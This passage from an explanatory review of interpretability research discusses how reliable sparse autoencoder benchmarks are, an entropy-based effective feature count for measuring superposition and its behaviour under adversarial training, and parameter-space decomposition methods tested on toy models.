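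*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used the same synthetic data to test the benchmarks themselves. It compared 35 trained autoencoders with a perfect reference that had 4,096 true directions and returned the exact feature values. Shi and colleagues report that this reference scored below 11 of the trained autoencoders on one widely used test, which measures how well removing selected units eliminates a misleading correlation. The settings that best recovered directions also differed from those that best detected when features were on. A single percentage for "features recovered" can't measure both, and percentages from different studies also depend on the data and the matching rule.

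### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use an autoencoder to estimate how many features a layer represents, without matching the units to known directions. They add up each unit's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all units. If p_j is unit j's share, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ_j p_j ln p_j)

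The negated sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. Four units with equal shares give F = 4. If one unit has 70% of the activation and three others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry its features without interference. Dividing F by the actual number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means lossy compression.

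They tested the measure on 100 standard toy networks with 20 features, 5 hidden neurons and different levels of sparsity. When they applied it directly to the toy networks' weights, its values had a correlation of 0.99 with the observed superposition patterns. They then trained an autoencoder with 40 units on 10,000 samples of each network's hidden activity. The autoencoders' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values from the toy networks' weights. By comparison, the squared norm of the autoencoders' own weights gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, although the expected range was 1 to 4.

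This is good evidence that the measure can rank toy networks by superposition, but weaker evidence that its absolute counts are right. Estimates can correlate highly with the reference and still be consistently too high or too low, and the reference is also a summary of the weights. Duplicates also inflate F. If two equally active features have one unit each, F is 2, but if two units share one of the features equally, F rises to 2.8. In a separate test on a small network, F kept growing with the size of the autoencoder when the sparsity penalty was weak, but levelled off when it was stronger. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical autoencoder settings instead of treating F as a literal count.

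They used the measure to test whether adversarial training always reduces superposition, as the 2022 toy experiment had suggested. They trained image classifiers on attacked images, varying attack strength, task difficulty and network size. F rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with a single layer of 8 hidden units lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

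Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features in networks with spare capacity and reduces the number of features in networks with little capacity. In a deeper network, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Some results don't fit this account neatly, such as cases where mild adversarial training increased F but stronger training reduced it below its starting value.

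These results are evidence against a universal reduction, but they don't refute the toy result, which came from small networks with known features. Nobody knows the true features of the image classifiers, and adversarial training could also change how well an autoencoder describes their activity. The experiments don't show whether changes in superposition cause changes in robustness.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

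Another approach looks for the parts of the network that process each feature. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a method that splits all of a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, meaning low-rank, and only a few should be needed for any one input.

In the standard toy model, the correct split is known. Each feature should have one component, containing column W_i and zeros in every other column. Five features in a plane therefore give five components, although two rank-one components would be enough to add up to W. Both of those would generally be needed on every input with an active feature, whereas with the five column components the network needs only the one for that feature. So it is the third requirement that favours the correct split.

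To score a decomposition, a researcher can find the component whose column best matches W_i and calculate the cosine between that column and W_i. The ratio of their lengths also matters, because the column could point in the right direction but be only half as long as W_i. The component's other columns should be close to zero; otherwise, the component mixes features.

Shi and colleagues report that the method recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks, including ones with superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduced a version that takes less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. This version splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and learns which pieces are needed for each input by randomly weakening the others. A mechanism that spans several matrices is split into several pieces, which someone then has to group. The correct groups were known in the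 toy tests, and the paper left finding groups automatically to later work.
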